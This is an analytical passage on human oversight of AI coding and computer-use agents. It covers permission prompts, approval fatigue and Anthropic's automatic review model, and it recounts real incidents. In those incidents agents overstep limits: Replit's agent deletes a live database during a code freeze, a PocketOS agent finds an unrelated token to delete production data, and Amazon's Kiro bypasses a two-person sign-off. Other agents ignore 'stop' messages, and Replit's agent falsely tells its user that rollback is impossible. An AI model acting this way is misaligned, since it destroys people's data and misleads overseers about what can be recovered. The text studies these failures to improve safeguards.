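Users outside experiments can choose when to get involved. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, predate today's agents but cover the whole course of a task.

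Developers did much of their oversight before the agent acted. They wrote standing instructions for a project and set limits, such as a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Then they planned with the agent, questioning its design, breaking the work into small pieces they could test separately, and sometimes writing the crucial code themselves to show what they wanted. One developer had learned not to be completely hands-off after an agent forgot its own technical decisions within hours and made conflicting ones elsewhere in the project.

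The developers rarely watched the agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the tasks were small and soon finished. Developers who did notice an agent going wrong found it hard to redirect. One reported having to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The lesson here seems to reverse the one from the trip to Japan because the developers differed from those participants in the two ways that matter. They knew things about their projects that the agent didn't, so they could add to its plan. They could also test the finished code and discard it if it failed, so an error found late usually did little harm, whereas a traveller can't get a refund on a non-refundable fare. Half of the practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to check the result.

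Several of the developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and checked it instead of the code. This is risky even for developers, because agents don't always follow their plans. The coding agents that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied dropped more than a quarter of their planned steps on average. In the *Waypoint* study, 7 of 18 accepted requests went unfulfilled even with ordinary plans. One of these requests was for a final check of the work against every requirement, which the agent copied into its plan but never ran.

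A limit set in advance can avoid this problem if the software enforces it, because it then applies whether or not the agent follows its plan or anyone is watching. But it covers only the dangers the user has thought of, and not everyone sets one. One developer had seen videos about customising an agent's actions but used the default mode and had "not messed around with the configurations too much".

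## Approving an agent's actions one by one: Claude Code's permission prompts

By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file change and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. (A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to list a folder or erase it.) In August 2026 Anthropic replaced these prompts with an automatic check by a second AI model. It argued that many people had stopped reading the prompts and that the model caught more dangerous commands than they did.

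### From asking every time to no checks

Claude Code has four main autonomy settings. The agent can ask each time, as it did under the old default. Developers who tire of this can grant standing permissions, for example by letting the agent run a code formatter without asking. They can also turn on auto mode, in which the second model reviews actions, or turn off all checks.

Standing permissions easily become too broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands by June 2026; 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python. The second kind is hardly narrower, since a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without automatic review, then, many users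 had hardly any review of the agent's actions.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading and searching files needs no review, and neither do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can inspect and undo later. Most other actions go to the second model. In a quick first stage, it allows or blocks the action, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks the action, it reasons through the case in a second stage and may reverse the decision. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

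The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the model to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been a colleague's. Auto mode should block such an action and tell the agent why, so that it can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

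Researchers also describe autonomy by the user's role. One scale runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tried this scale in a pilot survey, but developers found it hard to interpret. The scale also describes the role a setting assigns to the user, which may differ from what the user does. For example, a user assigned to be an approver may approve every prompt without reading it.

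On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had set a different default. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The data Anthropic published with the change come only from Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check protects people who use the other apps.

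### One dangerous command

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt didn't run anything dangerous. The automatic check judged the same commands.

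| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and the check blocked 89%. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the check would still have let 11% through. But testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both the check and a human would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

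Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after seeing too many, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt more often, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random.

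Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start of the session, so fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the misses. Some testers may already have had a habit of approving prompts without reading them. Others may not have understood the command, or may have seen no reason to protect a test environment.

That last possibility is a serious limit on the study. The participants weren't working on their own code and wouldn't have had to answer to an employer for a lost database. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The study also measured only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate of false alarms suggests that this check is far more selective, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the check and from Anthropic's own staff.

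Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when users leave the agent running. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This commercial interest doesn't invalidate the experiment, and a gap of 800 against 6 is far too large to be chance, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment with developers working on their own projects.

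### When automatic review is the better choice

Testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the check let through 116, about one eighth as many. If those rates hold in practice, auto mode does more harm than prompts only when agents attempt more than about eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode. They probably attempt more because they work for longer, but agents that go nine times longer without an interruption don't necessarily run nine times as many commands.

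However, Anthropic calls the switch "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. In its test, an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what an employee wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people who review each action carefully check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

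In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", the check counted this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, a mistake the user would have spotted at once.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm that was graded 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly asked for. Deleting rows from a live database is one example of harm at that level.

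These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flags each kind. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, 100,000 sessions of each kind would include 63 serious cases with manual approval and 72 with auto mode, so auto mode would have the higher rate of serious cases. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been doing different work.

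### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may well do so, but careful users would approve about the same share, because most commands are harmless.

Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and 20 of the requests are for things it should not do. Nadia reads every prompt and refuses 18 of the 20, along with 12 harmless requests that look odd to her. Omar reads none of them and refuses 30 at random.

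| User | Bad requests refused | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 18 | 2 | 12 | 97% |
| Omar | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 | 97% |

A perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests. Telling Nadia from Omar requires knowing which requests were bad, and the planted command is known to be bad. If ordinary users resemble the testers, they refuse a clearly dangerous command about four and a half times as often as an average one (13.6% against 3%). That would make them more discerning than Omar, who clicks blindly, but still much closer to him than to Nadia.

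Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and Anthropic sees this as a sign that they look at plans more closely than at commands. That is plausible, since plans come up less often and are written in ordinary language. But a plan also gives a developer more to disagree with, and rejecting one is often a way of asking for a change. If four in ten plans and three in 100 commands need changing, someone who reviewed both with equal care would reject them at those rates. The plan-editing experiment also showed that people can be poor judges of plans.

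Anthropic had earlier reported an approval rate of 93%. A fall in refusals from 7% to 3% could mean that users have grown careless, or that the agent now asks to take fewer actions they don't want.

### Fewer prompts in plainer words

People catch much more when the prompts are easier to judge. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget or announcing publicly that the user was away.

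One group approved every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight of the actions and passed ten to the user. The third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Setting | Overreach blocked | Prompts | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 60% | 18 | 142 |
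| Model review, then ask | 54% | 10 | 120 |
| User's own rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 |

The first group blocked 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. They had only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused. The group blocked this much even though the agent's overreach was mild. For example, 30 of the 34 members let it phone the airport to confirm the flight, a call nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome.

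The model in the second group referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, and users approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions. Claude Code's auto mode normally blocks flagged actions and lets the agent look for another way. So an automatic check can be excellent at detecting overreach and still protect users poorly if all it does is ask them.

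Setting rules in advance worked worst, because people seldom used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them because the user approved them when asked. The group approved 67% of the overreaching actions it was asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually.

Part of that gap arises because people who chose "never" for private information didn't see prompts about it. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Perhaps people who have set a rule feel they have already dealt with the risk, though Yan didn't test this. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited some of the rules group after random assignment had ended. All three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

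### Experienced users and what they check

Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its agents in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

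Anthropic's interpretation is that people change how they supervise the agent as they learn. Beginners approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This would be a sensible use of attention. However, an agent that runs without prompts does more in each step, which gives users more to interrupt, so the interruption rate could rise even if nobody were watching more closely. During complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it.

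Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who gave their agents more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without looking closely, but no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in autonomy and the kind of work for only 2%, so autonomy seems to reflect personal habit more than the stakes of the task.

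Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not much more careful about its actions. Of those who closely checked most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Checking the code can miss harmful actions, because reading a password file or deleting data may leave no trace in it. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users probably hear of more such problems, but the difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

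Approving a familiar, harmless action unread can be reasonable, and these are people's own accounts of their habits. The same caution applies to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

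### What developers ask for

Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. In 66% of the 175 answers, developers asked for more reliable work, which is consistent with putting reliability before oversight. But in 59%, they asked to see what the agent does (35%), keep it within limits (34%) or be able to undo its mistakes (19%), none of which reliability provides. One developer would be happy to give the agent broad freedom if it were hard for it "to create a large, silent failure".

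In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56.1% of respondents wanted finer control over permissions and 57.9% wanted a lasting record of the agent's actions. More detailed permissions would help only if people used them to make decisions, and the people in Yan's study mostly didn't. Developers may do better, since they know which folders matter. Still, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had already written their own rules for shell commands, and many of those rules excluded almost nothing.

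Permissions also can't fully express what the user meant. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and tried a different approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach, and showing in the prompt whether an action can be undone.

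### Repairing oversight by design

When users grew tired of approving actions, Anthropic had a model handle most approvals. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) favor improving the approver's job instead. They argue that supervising an agent erodes the skills needed to supervise it, because people who no longer do the work get out of practice and lose track of what is happening.

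Some of the proposed changes are to the software, and others are to how employers organise the work. An agent could finish a unit of work and show all the changes together, so the user reviews them once, in context. Before a consequential step, it could ask the user what assumption their approval rests on. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers notice.

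The evidence on approval prompts suggests that planted errors are more promising than breaks and rotation. Breaks and rotation address fatigue, but the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands before they had much chance to get tired. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a test with planted errors, and it showed how often people missed dangerous commands, which the approval rate could not show. Someone who knows that one prompt in 50 is planted also has a reason to read them all. But Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and people who use an agent for personal tasks, such as booking a holiday, have no employer to organise it.

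Some indirect evidence supports reviewing changes together. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the differences between old and new code were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. But reviewing changes together can't protect against an irreversible action unless the agent works on a copy or stops before taking that action.

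Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, by arguing that a searcher judges an existing page while a supervisor has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents may get worse if developers train them on tired users' approvals, because a confident, easily skimmed summary would earn more approvals than an honest account of a problem. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not as something anyone has measured in agents.

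Like Anthropic, they want automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Anthropic's check is good at recognising danger but sometimes wrong about what the user wanted. Developers know what they want, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run something risky. It would make sense for the check to handle danger and for the person to answer questions about intent.

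Such questions have to be few. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that asking too often can reduce safety. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's figures, suppose a person refuses 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the next 50. If the dangerous commands are spread evenly over the 100 prompts, the person stops 11% of them. If a check instead shows the person only 20 prompts, which contain 90% of the dangerous commands, they stop about 15% of the total. The gain is small because the person still misses most of the dangerous commands they see. It would be larger if the prompts were as easy to judge as Yan's.

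*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied four ways of dividing work between a person and an agent that operates websites, with 48 people using them on the live web. The strategies differed more reliably in how often people faced problematic actions than in how well people corrected them. People faced fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but their interventions didn't improve as much. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a moment called for their judgement, which having a stop button doesn't help them do.

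### Agents that learn when to ask

An agent could also learn which moments a particular user cares about, as the coding agent in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) does. Before building it, Shukla, Feng and Wang surveyed 21 software engineers. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up.

Hedwig's users can set hard limits, such as a folder the agent must never change, which the software enforces regardless of the model's output. For other actions, a statistical model computes a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, how much else it could affect, and how often the user has approved or refused similar actions. Depending on the score, Hedwig proceeds silently, proceeds and notes the action in a summary, or asks the user first. Each user decision adjusts the weights. After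 three refusals on one file, Hedwig becomes more cautious with that file, and after five approvals on another, it asks less often.

Shukla and colleagues tested this idea by having Hedwig and Claude Code each do the same two programming tasks, with only 11 changes in all. They gave Hedwig an invented history of decisions by a cautious developer, and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written rules. Another AI model judged that the agents should ask about four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code asked about only two of the four. When the invented developer was permissive and no questions were necessary, Hedwig still asked four and Claude Code asked none. The test shows that Hedwig can pick up a pattern, but it doesn't show that Hedwig protects anyone, because no real users took part.

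Approvals can also be misleading evidence of what a user wants. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, and that software should not take this as a lasting preference. In the test, Hedwig inferred that developers wanted fewer questions once they had approved at least 90% of requests. The typical Claude Code user, who approves 97%, would pass that threshold, as would both Nadia and Omar. Hedwig partly guards against this mistake by recording how carefully developers review changes. It also keeps asking about files it hasn't read before and about changes to parts of a program that other software relies on. These precautions account for the four unnecessary questions it asked the permissive developer.

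## When an agent's action cannot be undone: deleted databases, inboxes and drives

When a harmful action gets past both the user and the automatic checks, the damage depends on how fast someone can stop the agent and whether anyone can restore what it changed. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 differed widely in both respects. Most of the details come from the users' posts and screenshots, though Replit and Railway, two of the companies involved, confirmed the deletions on their systems.

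### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs from a user's descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, he repeated this to the agent many times, including eleven times in capital letters. When a database query came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

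Lemkin could only order the freeze in the chat, because Replit had no setting to enforce one. He didn't know that the version he was testing and the live app shared a single database. He discovered the deletion afterwards, so he couldn't stop it.

The agent then misled him about whether the data could be recovered. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", as Fortune (2025) reported, and told him that he couldn't roll the database back because it had destroyed every earlier version. But the rollback worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation. A user who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune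 that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement.

Within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database, which protects live data whether or not the agent obeys a freeze. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

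A user who rolls back in a panic could still recover the old code but not the missing data. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and restoring the live database takes a separate procedure.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

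1. The agent ran into login details that didn't match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for an API token (a password for programs) and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent Railway a single command, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore himself was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies, who were his customers, rebuild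 the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". One of those principles was a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane calls the reply a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since the model composed it afterwards. The deletion does show that the rule was not enough to prevent it.

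Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted it immediately. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. On either account, Crane had little chance of noticing the danger.

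Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). It has since applied the same 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delays the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

### A drive that skipped the recycle bin

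In late 2025, a developer in Greece was building an image-selection app with Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, and had no hosting company that could restore lost data. According to Techlomedia's *Google's Antigravity AI wiped a full drive*, he had turned on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands and change files without asking. Windows Central reports that he needed to restart a server, which meant clearing the project's cache of temporary files, so he asked the agent to do it.

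The agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which tells Windows to delete everything on drive D without asking for confirmation. The command also bypasses the recycle bin, where Windows normally puts files that a person deletes by hand. The developer got no prompt that would have let him refuse, and he learned what the command had done only after it ran. *Incident 1433* in the AI Incident Database records that his attempts to recover the files largely failed.

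TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that the agent apologised and suggested recovery software. Google said it was aware of the case and was investigating. In a post on Google's developer forum headed *CRITICAL BUG*, another user reported that Antigravity had mistaken a project folder for the entire C drive and started deleting Windows. That user blamed the default settings, not Turbo mode.

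### An agent that kept going when told to stop

Summer Yue had a better view of her agent than any of these users. She is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on whether AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini at her home and took instructions through a messaging app. For weeks it had tidied a small test inbox without trouble. She then gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so.

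In posts that Willison reproduced, she explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more text. The shortened version no longer contained her instruction to wait.

Yue watched the agent's commands appear on her phone. One would "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except for a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes. Her post about it drew close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

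OpenClaw had a working stop command, which aborts whatever the agent is doing when a message consists only of the word "stop". Yue never sent that word alone, as PC Gamer (2026) noted. OpenClaw passed her messages to the model as ordinary conversation, and the model didn't act on them. OpenClaw (2026) extended the command in a test release numbered for 24 February. It now recognises "stop openclaw", "please stop" and similar phrases, with or without exclamation marks and in several languages, as well as the exact words "do not do that". With this version, Yue could have stopped the agent at 6:01.

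Her 6:02 message, "Stop don't do anything", is not one of the stop phrases listed in the release notes. The software still requires the phrase to be the entire message. This is sensible, because an agent that halted at every "stop" would also halt when someone asked for a hotel near a bus stop. A stop button avoids the problem because users don't have to guess the right words.

Afterwards the agent told Yue "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This conflicts with her explanation that compaction had removed the instruction. But her question had mentioned the instruction, so the model could have given this reply even if the original was no longer in its context. The agent also saved her request as a permanent rule in its memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's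 AI Alignment director* explains that this file survives compaction, so the rule will at least stay in the model's context.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident after weeks of success with the test inbox. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacked specificity, because she had seen the agent handle a small inbox and assumed it would handle a large one the same way.

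### What goes wrong in 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, include these four cases among 695 documented incidents. They searched 3,754 records in two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, for the names of 98 agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked these against the linked news reports and dropped 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no breakdown between the agent and the people around it.

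Two of the researchers then described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped similar descriptions, and revised the groups with their colleagues over more than sixteen rounds. This produced a taxonomy of twelve failure modes in three stages, and one incident can belong to several modes. To test the definitions, the two researchers coded 139 incidents separately and agreed well on every mode (Cohen's kappa between 0.74 and 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

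| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | They can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | They can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | They can't pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
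| | Boundary violation | It does more than they asked | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Undetected failure | Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | They see the error too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| | Failed stop or handoff | They try to take back control and fail | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | They can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
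| | Overextended authority | It uses old permissions for new purposes | 44 | 28 |
| | Dependency | People come to rely on it too heavily | 54 | 5 |

"High autonomy" means that the agent leads the work and the user only delegates, approves or observes. The corpus includes chatbots and voice assistants as agents, so most of its incidents (453) involve low autonomy. Wang and colleagues use Replit as an example of insufficient control, PocketOS of no timely intervention, OpenClaw of a failed stop and Antigravity of no effective repair.

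The counts describe what people reported publicly, not how often agents fail. People seldom report a deletion that someone reverses in a minute, so the 42 cases without effective repair don't show that 6% of failures are beyond repair. The search also missed incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the corpus. At that rate, about 230 of the 2,775 belonged there, though all 23 fit the existing failure modes.

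The corpus also repeats mistakes and disagreements from its sources. Wang and colleagues write that Yue's agent "irreversibly deleted" more than 200 emails. But The Daily Star describes the emails as trashed and archived, the agent's own command mentioned trashing them, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent tried to delete them. Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so Yue could probably have recovered most of the emails.

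Of the 60 cases without timely intervention, 54 (90%) occurred at high autonomy, compared with 35% of all incidents. One would expect this when agents complete many steps before anyone looks. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common such failures are, however, because the corpus contains only publicly reported incidents.

### Instructions and technical limits

Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request. It reaches the model through the same channel as the task, where other inputs can outweigh it. A technical limit holds regardless of the model's output. Lemkin's freeze was only a request. An agent with no connection to the live database can't delete that database, even if it ignores every warning. Yue's instruction gave even less protection because, by her account, the model no longer had it.

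Yue's typed instructions worked for weeks, and such instructions are still useful when a lapse would do little harm, as when an agent forgets once that a traveller wants no early flights. But they are a poor defence when a single lapse would be a disaster.

Technical limits fail too, usually because an agent acts with a person's permissions. In December 2025 an Amazon engineer assigned the coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Amazon required two people to sign off on changes to live systems, but Kiro had inherited the engineer's elevated access and could bypass the rule. It deleted and rebuilt an environment, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The PocketOS agent likewise got around the limits of its task by finding a token. Limits therefore have to apply to the agent itself and cover every route to the data.

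Limits on an agent's access are also imprecise. The Antigravity user could have confined the agent to the project folder, which would have protected the rest of the drive. But the agent had to be able to delete files inside that folder, and file permissions don't depend on whether a file is a useless cache or a week's work.

People who put reliability first may answer that a better model wouldn't have deleted these things at all. Wang and colleagues reply that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much it does between the points where the user is involved, and that these settings determine what a user can see, stop and undo. This is plausible, but the incidents can't confirm it because nobody ran the same model on the same task under different settings, a test that Wang and colleagues propose for the future.

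Crane was using what he considered the best model available. His case shows that such a model could still make this mistake, but not how often. Even a low rate affects many people when agents are widely used. If an agent destroys something important once in 100,000 sessions and people run a million sessions a day, there will be about ten such losses a day. More reliable agents would reduce that number, but each person affected would still need a way to get the data back.

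### What an undo depends on

Wang and colleagues' second main argument is that nobody can add an undo button after an agent has acted. An action can be undone only if it leaves intact whatever is needed to reverse it. Replit had kept earlier versions of Lemkin's database, so he got it back, although the agent had told him he couldn't. The Antigravity command left no copy of what it deleted in the recycle bin.

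How an agent performs an action therefore matters as much as the action itself. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of agents that operate software, notes that two ways of acting can look equally capable but differ in how much damage they can do and how easily someone can reverse it. Deleting a folder by hand in Windows normally sends it to the recycle bin, while `rmdir` deletes it permanently. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Companies built these protections into graphical interfaces, but agents often use text commands and APIs, which have fewer of them. Railway responded by applying the same delay to deletions through its API.

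A copy is useful only if it survives the deletion and lasts until someone notices. Crane's backups didn't survive because they were inside the volume that the agent deleted. A 48-hour delay would have been enough for Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes. It wouldn't help a company whose agent deletes one customer's records on a Friday if nobody looks for them until the following week. Recovering from unnoticed errors requires copies kept for weeks or months.

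Restoring a copy also discards every change made since that copy. With hourly copies, a user loses at most an hour's work, whereas PocketOS at first had to restore a copy that was three months old. The user also has to know that the copy exists. The software can look up which copies it holds and show them to the user, which is safer than letting the model answer from memory.

### Sorting an assistant's actions

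Suppose the traveller planning her weekend in Lisbon lets an agent handle her email and bookings. It will take 62 actions that change something. She could sort these actions by whether she can undo them and how much harm a mistake would do.

| Action | Number | Reversible? | Stakes | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit her itinerary | 12 | Yes, from an earlier version | Low | Snapshot before each edit |
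| Delete old travel emails | 40 | Yes, while they are in the trash | Medium | Trash folder that the agent can't empty |
| Email the hotel about her arrival time | 3 | Not once sent | Low | Ten-minute delay with a cancel button |
| Buy museum and tram tickets | 5 | No | Low | Spending cap of €60 in total |
| Buy a non-refundable flight | 1 | No | High | Human approval |
| Send a passport scan to her host | 1 | No | High | Human approval |

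She gets two approval prompts instead of 62, so she is less likely to approve them out of habit. She can leave the other 60 actions to the agent because she can reverse them, cancel them or accept the loss if they go wrong.

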